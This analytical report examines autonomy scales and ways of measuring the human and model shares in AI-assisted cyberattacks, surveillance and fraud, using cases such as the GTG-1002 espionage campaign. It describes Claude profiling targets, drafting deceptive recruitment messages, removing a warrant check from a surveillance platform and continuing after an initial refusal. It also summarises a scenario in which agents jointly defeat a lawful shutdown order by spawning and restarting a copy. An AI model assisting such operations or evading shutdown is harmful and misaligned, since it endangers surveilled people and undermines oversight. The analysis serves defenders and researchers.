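A survey suggests that such a person might catch wrong or vague details in a phishing email. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. The odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28% with each level of detail, but wrong or vague ones made workers suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, and the study recorded only what they said they would do.

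### Who acts on a file

Anthropic describes an operator in China, GTG-14010, who tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units. The company thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Separate software collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used the messages to profile people, noting money troubles, separated families and disillusionment, and scored how approachable each person seemed.

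The operator held the conversations but did not speak Arabic. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator could decide whether to send a message, but depended on Claude to understand both the messages and the replies. Claude refused some requests, including one for covert interrogation. It also formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer, who would run the informants. Nothing is known about what that officer did, if there was one.

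In a second Chinese case, GTG-14021, it isn't clear who chose the targets. Anthropic first writes that a police academy student identified ten private citizens for "control", the security services' word for measures against people they consider troublesome. But it later writes that Claude initially refused to produce a report and then, after further prompting, wrote guidance that named the ten. The measures included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews and watching their movements. If the student's material already singled out these people, Claude only assigned them to categories; otherwise, it chose citizens for the police to act against. Anthropic doesn't say whether the police acted against them.

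A model can also help remove an approval step that long predates AI. In Mali, security services need a court order to obtain certain phone records. A consultant there used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, and to remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. An intelligence officer still picks the number, but the platform doesn't require a court order. Models on the intelligence service's own machines write the dossiers, so the platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

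The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that governments are "effectively automating parts of the job". He thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. His claim about targets is plausible for groups such as Uyghurs and dissidents, but less certain for individuals, as the list of ten shows.

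### The last step compared with hacking

| Operation | Choosing the audience or victim | Writing or talking | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in Bangui | Operator | Claude, from talking points | Station and allied outlets |
| False news network | Agency, perhaps its customers | Claude, from templates | Software published |
| Date Bait | Scammers chose a type; victims clicked | Chatbot, then staff with ChatGPT | Staff extracted payments |
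| Dating apps | Users joined the apps | Mostly Claude | App sold coins |
| Recruitment in Syria | Operator, using Claude's profiles and scores | Operator, through Claude | Probably a case officer |
| Ten citizens | Student or Claude | None described | Police, if anyone acted |

Publishing is easier to automate than the decisions about money that hackers have kept for themselves. A publishing script can run on a schedule with nobody present, as GTG-10007's collection agents can, and a bad article does its operator almost no harm. The Bangladeshi operator managed without a committee, though the MEK-linked group kept one.

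Cashing out seems about as hard to automate in fraud as it is in hacking. Software can handle it when the price is fixed, but people still do it when someone has to judge how much a victim can pay and overcome resistance, whether the victim is a company facing a ransom demand or a man who thinks he has joined a dating club.

Detaining or summoning a person identified through surveillance is the hardest step to automate, because it takes officers and the power of a state. But the officers may be acting on a model's choice of whom to detain or summon. They also lack a hacker's reason to check the model's output, which is that a false password wastes the hacker's time. If a model lists the wrong person, the police can still summon that person, who never saw the file and bears most of the harm.

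## Do existing scales of autonomy fit operations shared by people and models?

Designers of cars, robots and office software made most of the existing scales of autonomy for cooperative users. Investigators who borrow a scale to describe an attack usually want one level for the whole operation. The espionage campaign of September 2025, GTG-1002, is a good test of this approach because Anthropic described which steps required human input. Most of the scales describe some part of the campaign well, but no single-level scale describes all of it, because people chose the victims and approved a few steps while Claude did nearly everything in between.

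### Scales with a single level

The oldest of these scales comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated vehicles that find and recover underwater objects. The scale's ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything. In the middle, small differences in wording mean large differences in control. At level 4 the computer picks an action and the person decides whether to carry it out. At level 5 the computer carries it out if the person approves, which puts the person "in the loop". At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, which puts the person "on the loop". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

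SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels for cars, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in limited conditions and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of those conditions. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without a driver taking over, and a Level 5 car can drive in any conditions a person could manage.

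A level of driving automation means little without the conditions it applies to, which engineers call the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The levels describe individual features, so one car can have several levels. An attack agent could come with a similar statement of conditions, for instance that it acts alone only inside networks its operator has named.

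The driving levels don't cover the choice of journey. An earlier edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), excludes "determining whether, when and where to travel" from the driving task, so even a fully automated car goes where its passenger sends it. This exclusion makes sense for traffic safety, but an investigator of an attack most wants to know who decided whether, when and where to attack.

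Two newer scales name roles. *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that Lassiter and Bent cover in their survey, names the AI's role. The AI starts as a tool for routine parts of a task, then becomes a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and finally an agent that works alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name the user's role instead:

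- An **operator** drives the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks.
- A **consultant** gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An **approver** steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other influence on it.

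The terms are easy to misread. On this scale, "operator" is the role in which the user does the most, but the operator of an attack may do very little. "Consultant" means the AI in one paper and the person in the other.

Sophos designed its three labels specifically for attacks. In an AI-generated attack, the model makes something, such as a script or a phishing email, and a person uses it. In an AI-augmented attack, the model contributes while the attack is running. In an AI-orchestrated attack, it carries out the steps towards a goal that a person has set. Defenders can use the labels to help choose a response. Security software can still catch a malicious program that a model wrote because it can examine the program, but it has more trouble when a model decides the commands at run time.

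Sophos's example of an augmented attack is LameHug, malware from 2025 that queried an online model for commands to run on Ukrainian government computers. Sophos describes responsibility in augmented attacks as shared, but malware like this can run with no person present. The label is therefore a better guide to when the AI took part than to how much a person decided.

### Scales with several parts

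Sheridan later helped to divide his own scale by function. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree, for example by letting a machine collect and sort all the information while a person makes the decision. In the same year Sheridan remarked that people had taken the original ten levels more seriously than expected.

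The four functions fit any single decision in an attack. But an intrusion contains hundreds of decisions, and the division of work between people and the AI changes, so an investigator would have to apply the framework again at each stage.

Shneiderman (2020) instead separated how much the computer does from how much control the person has, and argued that a system can have a lot of both. The furniture thief with approval gates comes close to this, because his agent executed everything but he could have ended the attack at three points. The distinction matters for the French agency's network of 70 false news sites, which would rank high on a scale that measures the person's absence but low on one that measures the model's freedom.

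Mayoral-Vilches adapted the driving levels to security testing and added columns for four activities: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (applying countermeasures). At Level 2 a system can plan by itself, at Level 3 it can also scan and exploit, and at Levels 4 and 5 it can do all four. Because the columns are the same for Levels 4 and 5, a further rule separates them. A system can't be Level 5 if a person could veto something at any point. Another rule caps a system at Level 3 if a person has to click before it can continue.

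The fourth column doesn't suit attacks well. An intruder has little reason to protect the victim's network, so the columns would keep an attack tool at Level 3 no matter how autonomously it ran. The framework exploit_agent, which Google says exploited websites without approval, would then have the same level as a campaign that needed approval three times.

Mayoral-Vilches also applies the scale to XBOW, a commercial testing system that its maker called fully autonomous. XBOW's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws. He counts this as a person in the loop, which lowers the whole system's level on the scale. But the review took place after XBOW had found the flaws, so it affected what the company reported, not what the system had already done to anybody's website.

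*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, links these levels to styles of working. It matches automation to Levels 0 to 2, augmentation to Levels 2 to 4 and agency to Levels 4 and 5. A tool at Level 2 or Level 4 could therefore fit two styles, so its level alone would not show how people work with it.

### One campaign on seven scales

Sophos itself classified GTG-1002 as an orchestrated attack. The other rows of the table apply each scale's definitions to Anthropic's account.

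| Scale | Where GTG-1002 fits | What the fit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 at the approval gates, about level 7 between them | People chose the organisations, which is level 1 |
| SAE International | Closest to Level 3 | Claude stopped for permission, not because it had reached its limits |
| *Levels of AGI* | Expert | Between gates, Claude worked alone like an agent |
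| Feng and colleagues | User as approver | The sub-agents' user was another instance of Claude |
| Sophos | Orchestrated | The label would be the same without any gates |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gathering, analysing and acting highly automated; decisions shared | The sharing changed from stage to stage |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 | No column for choosing a victim, lateral movement or exfiltration |

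The driving scale fits worst. A Level 3 car hands control to the driver when it can't continue, whereas the espionage operators read a report and gave permission, and Claude then carried on with the work.

### Two levels at once

No single level describes GTG-1002 well. On the 1978 scale, its levels of 1, 5 and 7 average a little over 4, the level at which the computer picks an action and the person carries it out, but Claude carried out nearly every action. The levels are also only ranks, so the steps between them may not be equal, as an average assumes. Using the highest level would hide the gates, and using the lowest would make the campaign look like manual work.

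Other operations are also hard to place under a single label. Sophos put the attacks on Mexican government bodies under two of its labels. The Russian group GTG-20006 directed its phishing closely, while scheduled jobs copied victims' files with nobody involved.

Some scales assume that agents gain freedoms in a fixed order. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing agents in which an agent at level A2 may take a consequential action only after a person approves it. At A3 it may act alone within limits, and at A4 it may also delegate to other agents. The instance of Claude that led GTG-1002 delegated tasks like an A4 agent but waited for permission like an A2 agent. The levels are meant only for the paper's own scheme, and companies that adopt it can build agents to match them, but attackers can combine these freedoms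 in whatever way works for them.

### Agents that answer to other agents

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or an AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot then consults a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

This definition works well for designers of multi-agent systems, who need to plan how the agents will interact, but an investigator can't use it to tell whether a person approved anything. If a sub-agent asks the lead agent for permission, the lead agent counts as its user and approver. Every agent in an operation could therefore have an approver without any person being involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to this, since one of them gave the others hundreds of assignments without any instruction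 from OpenAI. An investigator therefore has to trace each order back until they find the person who gave it or establish that no person did.

Autonomy levels assigned to individual agents can also be correct and still mislead about what the agents can do together. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) imagine five agents that run a government's computing infrastructure just after the executive has lawfully ordered a risky AI system to stop. A scheduling agent can create a standby copy of the system, which the order doesn't cover because the copy didn't exist when the order was issued. A second agent, which keeps important services running, can then restart the copy. Neither agent can defeat the order alone from the starting position, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can.

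This analysis was done by hand for one imagined design, without running any agents, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The reasoning still applies to GTG-1002, whose operators depended on tasks that each looked harmless. A reviewer who rated only the sub-agent that tested passwords would have found a narrow tool with little freedom and learned almost nothing about the attack.

### How a system is built and how an attacker uses it

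Several scales classify a product by its design. Under J3016, the driving standard, the manufacturer determines a system's level and defines its proper use. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car is misusing it, but the car is still Level 2. The user-role scale also depends on how involved the designers meant the user to be, which is useful to developers.

A published autonomy level for Claude Code would not have described either the extortion or the espionage operation, because attackers don't keep to the intended use. Claude Code's default settings would make its user an approver or give them a more involved role, but in a simulated session from the extortion case the criminal had switched off the confirmations. The espionage group built its own scaffold, so it was in effect the manufacturer and could set its own level.

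Testing doesn't close this gap. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets increasing help until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This measures the least human involvement the agent needs, but an attacker may involve people more because a mistake would be serious, or less because it doesn't matter to the attacker if most attempts fail. BOSSAI's operator told error-prone agents not to ask questions, although the agents probably needed a good deal of help by this measure.

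A design also can't show whether users read what they approve, a problem that Feng and colleagues list as an open question for approvers.

### Who chose the aim?

Most of these scales cover only what happens after someone has given the machine a task. Even at the highest level of the user-role scale, the agent starts from a user's request. The thief who named a furniture chain and went to bed would count as an observer. So would an operator who told an agent to pick any retailer and rob it, and so would OpenAI's staff while their agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The scale shows whether people acted during the run, but not whether they chose the victim or wanted an attack at all.

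*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) does include the choice of target. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions, without a person approving each engagement in real time. A state sets the weapon's operating limits. A system falls outside the definition if a person authorises each action against each target, and the paper excludes three incidents for that reason.

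GTG-1002 is hard to classify under this test because the answer depends on what counts as a target. People chose every target organisation, but Claude chose many of the target computers and acted on them with only occasional approval. A yes-or-no definition can't record both facts. It also excludes criminals who act without a state's authorisation, however autonomous their agents are.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody keeps the authority to override it or withdraw its task, regardless of where its goals came from. By this definition, the sleeping thief's agent is not autonomous, because he can cancel the job when he wakes up, but the user-role scale would put the same agent at its highest level. An agent that its maker can no longer recall would be autonomous even if the maker had written all its goals.

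Both definitions are useful, but for different purposes. Anyone trying to stop an attack needs to know whether the agent can be recalled, while anyone trying to work out who is responsible needs to know who chose the target. A single scale of autonomy cannot record both facts separately.

### Why people keep using single levels

Simple labels are a serious advantage during an incident. Sophos intends its labels for when a case comes in and defenders need to name it quickly and unambiguously. They can use other tools for detailed analysis later. Analysts who have to fill in twelve cells of a table before filing a report will probably leave most of them blank.

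Shared labels also make it possible to count incidents. Sophos points out that a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would mean nothing if the total included both phishing emails written by a chatbot and coding agents that had installed compromised software. Even three rough categories would show whether the growth was in AI-written emails or in attacks that agents carried out. Comparisons over time need categories that many people can apply in the same way, which is more likely if the categories are coarse.

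A single level of autonomy is most useful for rules, because a regulator or an employer can set a maximum. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer who added a powerful tool would have to renew the certificate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns a kind of accountability to each of five permitted levels. At the lowest, the person who started a task corrects its errors directly. At the third, people supervise agents that act across a whole workflow. At the highest, agents work across an organisation, and failures point to bad policy or oversight. An organisation should not allow a level whose accountability it isn't prepared to accept.

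Rating an operation by its most autonomous step also resolves part of the objection about mixed operations. If an agent waits for approval at nine steps and acts alone at the tenth, a safety rule can reasonably be based on the tenth. The same convention works badly for describing attacks, because most of the recent operations had some job that ran unattended. Nearly all of them would be rated at the top of the scale, including those in which people chose every victim.

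Neighbouring levels of autonomy can differ little in practice, so a rule based on them has to treat them with care. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money entirely by itself with one that needs a user's simple approval to do it. A safety test based on unaided success would treat the first as more dangerous, although the second can do the same once a user clicks to approve.

Researchers have argued about the value of levels for decades. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defended the approach against doubts about its usefulness to designers, and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of them. Jamieson and Skraaning were less hopeful, writing that models from their field had shown little ability to predict performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes. Attacks differ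 from industrial control in many ways, but this record gives little reason to expect that an autonomy level alone will predict how much damage an attack does.

Mayoral-Vilches lists four activities in separate columns but still gives each system a single level from 0 to 5, perhaps because a single level is convenient.

### A stage-by-stage profile

A stage-by-stage profile can take the form of a short table, with a row for each stage from the choice of victim to the use of the results. Besides who decided and who executed, each row records what a person could have stopped before it happened and how solid the evidence is. For GTG-1002, Anthropic's report supports a profile like this:

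| Stage | Who decided | Who executed | What a person could stop in advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim and victims | Operators | Operators | Everything | Clear |
| Reconnaissance | Claude, within phases set by the framework | Claude | The start; perhaps the move to testing | Accounts differ on a review at the end |
| Break-in | Claude proposed; operators decided | Claude | Use of the exploit, but not the tests before it | Clear |
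| Lateral movement | Claude chose the machines | Claude | Use of stolen credentials, at least on sensitive systems | Scope of the approval unclear |
| Exfiltration | Claude selected and sorted; operators chose the final targets | Claude | Further copying, but not what Claude had already read | Clear on the order of steps |
| Using the results | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Signs of a handover to other teams |

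"Clear" here means that Anthropic's account is consistent, not that anybody else has confirmed it.

The executing column barely changes between rows, while the others change a good deal. Claude executed every stage of the intrusion, so a label based on execution would make the campaign look almost fully autonomous. The gates show where the operators could have ended the campaign and where ending it would have been too late to prevent harm. The last row is mostly empty, which a single autonomy level would have hidden.

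Four conventions make profiles easier to compare:

- Standing instructions count as a person's decision made in advance, with a note of how specific they were. "This company" and "any retailer with weak security" are different entries.
- If one agent gives orders to another, the profile names the person at the top of the chain, or states that investigators found none.
- A review counts as approval only if the next step waited for it.
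- "Unknown" is a permitted answer and differs from "nobody".

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a similar idea to govern legitimate security work. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action in each phase of a software project, and separates three human roles that discussions of "human oversight" usually merge. So a rule can work without assigning one level to the whole system, as long as somebody decides which actions belong in which class. An organisation can set these levels for its own agents, but an investigator has to reconstruct the equivalent for somebody else's, usually from incomplete records.

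The profile above therefore needs much more data than Sophos's one-word description, because it has six rows and four columns to fill. The model's developer may have the prompts and the victim may have traces of the intrusion, but neither normally sees the operators discussing whom to attack or what to do with the files. For several of the 2026 cases, an accurate profile would have "unknown" in many places. Operators who switch between models, as BOSSAI's did, spread the evidence across companies that may never compare it.

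The profile also depends on judgement, sometimes at the most important points. Reconnaissance in GTG-1002 continued after the break-in, so two analysts might divide the stages differently. They might also disagree about who decided on the break-in. In Anthropic's worked example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the exploit. One analyst could say that the operator decided, because the exploit needed approval, while another could say that Claude decided and the operator merely let it proceed. The first answer follows the definition of a deciding role, but it doesn't show how carefully the operator read the findings.

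Analysts can reduce these disagreements by recording observable facts, such as the length of the review and whether the operator ever refused, and by having two people fill in the table separately. Both take time that a defender in the middle of an incident may not have, so a quick label can come first and the profile later. An analyst can shorten a finished profile to a label such as "orchestrated, with human approval before break-in", but can't recover the profile from the label.

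If the evidence allows only two entries per stage, the most useful are who chose the target and what a person could have stopped. An entry for who executed the work would be less useful, because it would be "agent" in most of the recent intrusions.

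## How can the human and the machine share be measured?

A stage-by-stage profile records who decided what, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much of an attack people did. Anthropic gave such a figure for GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of September 2025, putting Claude's share at 80 to 90%. Other ways of counting put the human share of the same campaign anywhere from under 1% to about half.

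### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

Anthropic writes that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" and that the operators' direct engagement made up 10 to 20% of "total effort". These are shares of different totals, even though the percentages add up to 100. Choosing an organisation to attack, for example, is strategic work, so it counts towards total effort but not tactical work.

Anthropic doesn't name a unit either, such as requests, commands, finished tasks or hours. It bases its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. The pace is good evidence that nobody typed each command, but calculating a percentage also requires a count of what people did. Anthropic adds that Claude read far more data than it wrote, and concludes that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. That is plausible, although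 a person who pasted in long files and asked short questions would produce the same imbalance.

The estimate probably excludes much of the human work, such as building the scaffold and whatever other teams later did with the group's access. It also excludes any work the operators did by hand or with another company's model.

The figure is also close to normal for Claude Code. Claude made roughly 80% of the execution decisions in the ordinary sessions that Anthropic studied. The two figures may count different things, but a group that left 80% of the hands-on work to the model was using it much as a programmer does.

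### Five measures

An investigator with complete records could apply at least five measures. The last column shows how they apply to GTG-1002, as far as the public record allows.

| Measure | Formula or rule | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | Human actions ÷ (human actions + model actions) | Probably under 1% human, if each request is an action |
| Share of time | Human minutes ÷ (human minutes + model minutes) | About 1 to 14% human |
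| Human decisions | Count the points where the operation waited for a person to decide | Three gates in the full report; "4-6" in the announcement |
| Unattended run | Time from one human input to the next | 2 to 6 hours in the data-theft example |
| Removal test | Take away the people or the model, leave the rest alone, and see what fails | Without people, nothing starts; without Claude, probably fewer and slower attacks |

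### Actions

Anthropic gives no total for the requests, only "thousands" at the peak. If an attack on one organisation took 1,000 requests and five human decisions, people would account for 5 of the 1,005 actions, or about 0.5%. To reach Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20%, they would have had to act between 111 and 250 times, and nothing in its account suggests that they did. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be a simple count of requests.

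Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the spies' work would mean four to nine model actions for each human action. In the ordinary sessions, Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. If each instruction counts as one human action, Claude's share was about 83% with novices and 92% with experts, so the experts handed over a larger share than Anthropic estimated for the spies.

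The measure also gives a larger share to whoever works in small, quick steps. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, timed the commands in attacks that people and agents shared, and found a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands with a person at the controls and 1.4 seconds with an agent (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*). If each worked for an hour at that pace, the person would issue about 150 commands and the agent about 2,570, so the agent would account for 94% of the actions but only half of the working time.

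Real agents don't keep up that pace. In one of the attacks, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of one every 10.5 seconds, presumably because it worked in bursts. The difference between people and agents is smaller than the medians imply, but still large enough to make a command count a poor measure of who did more.

### Time

The full report on GTG-1002 contains two timed examples, one of a break-in and one of data theft. The table shows the human share for different combinations of run time and review time.

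| | Break-in | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Longest run, shortest review | 2 ÷ 242 = 0.8% | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% |
| Shortest run, longest review | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14.3% |
| Shortest run, shortest review | 2 ÷ 62 = 3.2% | 5 ÷ 125 = 4.0% |
| Longest run, longest review | 10 ÷ 250 = 4.0% | 20 ÷ 380 = 5.3% |

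People's share of the time ranges from about 1 to 14%, but the extremes require unlikely combinations, such as a two-minute review of four hours' work. If longer runs led to longer reviews, their share was 3 to 5%, well below people's 10 to 20% share of effort in the same report.

The examples cover only part of the human work, which may explain the gap. For a target that needed the longest version of both runs, Claude worked for ten hours and the operator spent 30 minutes on the two reviews. If people did 10 to 20% of the work, they would have spent 67 to 150 minutes in total, including 37 to 120 minutes on other tasks. Choosing the target, setting up the cover story and checking stolen passwords could easily take that long. Anthropic's numbers are consistent if "effort" means time, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

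Counting the time spent building the scaffold could change the result a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that two programmers spent four weeks on it, or 320 hours. Spread over 30 targets, that adds almost 11 hours per target and raises the people's share of the work on the target above to about 53%. The share would fall again if the group reused the scaffold on more targets.

Measuring the human share by time can also mislead, because the share can rise when the operator does no extra work. If a faster model does a four-hour job in two hours and the operator still spends ten minutes on the review, the human share rises from 4% to almost 8%. The share also depends on how parallel work is counted. If ten sub-agents work side by side for an hour, the machine time is either one hour or ten, so a ten-minute review is either 14% of the total or less than 2%.

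None of these percentages measures control. In the break-in example, the operator worked for only a few minutes but decided whether Claude would use the exploit it had spent most of its time preparing.

### Decisions

The figure of "4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign comes from Anthropic's announcement, not its full report. If people had made four to six decisions for each of the roughly 30 targets, the total would be 120 to 180. The real number was probably lower, because most of the attempts failed. A low estimate is 42, which assumes one choice for each target and three approvals for each of the four break-ins that VentureBeat counted.

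Counting human decisions comes closer to measuring control than calculating the human share of actions, because it leaves out the thousands of steps that nobody had to think about. But it counts picking a government agency as a target the same as approving one password. Pointless requests for permission also inflate the count. If a tool asked permission for each of 1,000 commands, the count would be 1,000 human decisions, even though the user had probably stopped reading the requests. Experienced users of Claude Code often avoid this by turning the requests off, whereas the spies kept a few approvals at points where a mistake could have serious consequences.

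### Unattended runs and ordinary use

The two timed examples differ in when a person stepped in. In the break-in, the approval came partway through Claude's one to four hours, so its longest stretch without a person was shorter than the total and could have been as little as half an hour. In the data theft, Claude completed all its steps before the operator's review, so it may have worked alone for the full two to six hours.

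The data-theft run was unusually long compared with ordinary use. In October 2025, the month after Anthropic discovered the campaign, no more than one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted over 25 minutes. The run lasted about five to fourteen times that long.

The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's study of ordinary use timed single turns of the model, and a turn ends when Claude stops. The espionage framework could start a new turn by itself, so a six-hour run may have consisted of dozens of short turns with no human input between them. The framework may therefore explain much of the difference.

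The length of an unattended run is one of the more useful measures because it is easy to define and hard to inflate. But it doesn't show what the person arranged beforehand. An agent could run all night whether the person gave it a detailed plan or only the words "make money".

### Removing the people or the model

The removal test asks what would have failed if one side had been missing. Let V be the result of an attack, such as the number of organisations that the attackers got into:

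- People's contribution = V(people and model) − V(model alone)
- Model's contribution = V(people and model) − V(people alone)

Suppose the group broke into four organisations with Claude, the same people would have broken into one in the same weeks without it, and Claude in the same framework would have broken into none without them. The people's contribution is then four break-ins, the number that wouldn't have happened without them, and Claude's is three by the same measure. These contributions add up to seven, although only four break-ins took place. When an attack needs both sides, most of the result depends on each of them, so their contributions don't convert into percentages that add up to 100.

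Applied to GTG-1002, the test clearly shows that the attacks depended on people. Without them there would have been no target and no cover story, and if the framework really waited for human approval at its gates, every run would have stopped at the first one. It is less clear how much the attacks depended on Claude. The group used mostly open-source tools that skilled attackers can run themselves, so people could have tried any one of these intrusions without it. They would have struggled to attack 30 organisations at that pace, but nobody knows how many people the group had or how many break-ins they would have managed.

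The test leaves the rest of the framework unchanged, so it shows what this attack depended on, which may differ from what a redesigned attack would need. It is also the only one of the five measures that measures uplift. The other four would assign the model almost no share in the case of the thief who used a chatbot.

### How many attacks could one person supervise?

If an operator only has to review what the agents produce, one person can look after several attacks at once. The most that one person could manage is:

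N = (human minutes + model minutes) ÷ human minutes

The number of attacks one person can run at once is 1 divided by the human share of the time. That gives 7 to 121 attacks in the break-in example and 7 to 73 in the data-theft example. If longer runs also have longer reviews, the range across both examples narrows to 19 to 31. Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20% of total effort. If effort means time, that gives only 5 to 10 attacks, which agrees with Logan Graham's comparison to a team of ten with one manager.

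If each person handled 5 to 10 attacks, the 30 targets would have needed three to six people at a time, or only one or two if each person handled 19 to 31. Anthropic doesn't say how many people there were.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the operator only reviews reports, switches between victims instantly, and always has a report waiting when the last one is finished. In practice, reports would sometimes arrive together. The agents could wait, since an idle agent costs little to run, but the operator might start to skim. An operator who wanted to be busy only half of the time could handle about 10 to 15 attacks in the middle case. BOSSAI's operator exceeded the limit at times, when the twelve agents produced more data than one person could handle.

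### A score for 832 accounts

All five measures need a detailed reconstruction of each attack, which is impractical for hundreds of cases. For their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues instead scored how concerning each case was. They chose accounts that Anthropic knew enough about and worked from a summary of each one's activity. Their AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) is a sum:

ARiES = threat profile + model's contribution to the harm + observed or potential impact

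Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify which cases deserve a defender's attention, and for that purpose a zero in one factor shouldn't cancel the others. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. The user means no harm, but someone should still look at the case. Another is an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim yet.

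Adding the component scores hides how much came from the person and how much from the model. In an invented example, an expert who barely used the model might score 35 for threat, 5 for the model's contribution and 20 for impact, while a novice who left everything to it might score 5, 35 and 20. Both total 60. The model's contribution is the relevant component here, but even that measures how much the model helped rather than how much it decided.

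Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Other work inside a victim's network, such as stealing passwords from a compromised machine, was three to five times as common among the riskiest accounts as in the group overall. Common preparatory work, such as hiding malicious code, hardly distinguished the riskiest accounts from the rest.

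Some of this link may come from the scoring itself. The study lists lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight, so accounts that did it would tend to score higher whatever else they did. Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). They don't report a similar check for lateral movement.

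The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The correlation for technical skill was about as weak, at 0.28. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or Claude Code also didn't matter. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, so access to an agent no longer distinguished one account from another.

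Technique counts also depend on who counts. Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques in GTG-1002, while MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the same campaign. The median account in the study used 16.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also found that people asked less often for help developing tools and more often for help finding accounts inside networks. This suggests that attackers were using models later in their attacks, but it doesn't show that the attacks had become more autonomous. A person who asks for advice before each move through a network and a person whose agent moves by itself would both count as using the model for lateral movement.

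### Has ATT&CK closed the gap?

Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK, which had no entries for an agent that orchestrates a whole attack, changes course in response to what it finds, or acts without human intervention. MITRE replaced version 18 with version 19 on 28 April 2026, before their study appeared in June.

Version 19 of MITRE's catalogue introduced techniques and campaigns in which attackers used AI in live operations, according to the technical site Hermes Codex. The entry for GTG-1002 includes two AI-related items: the files in which Claude documented the attack, listed under "Generate Content", and the group's access to Claude Code, listed under "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence". As of August, the entry had no technique for the orchestration. Its introductory summary mentions that the operators divided the attacks into tasks for agents, but a defender who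 searches by technique won't find that.

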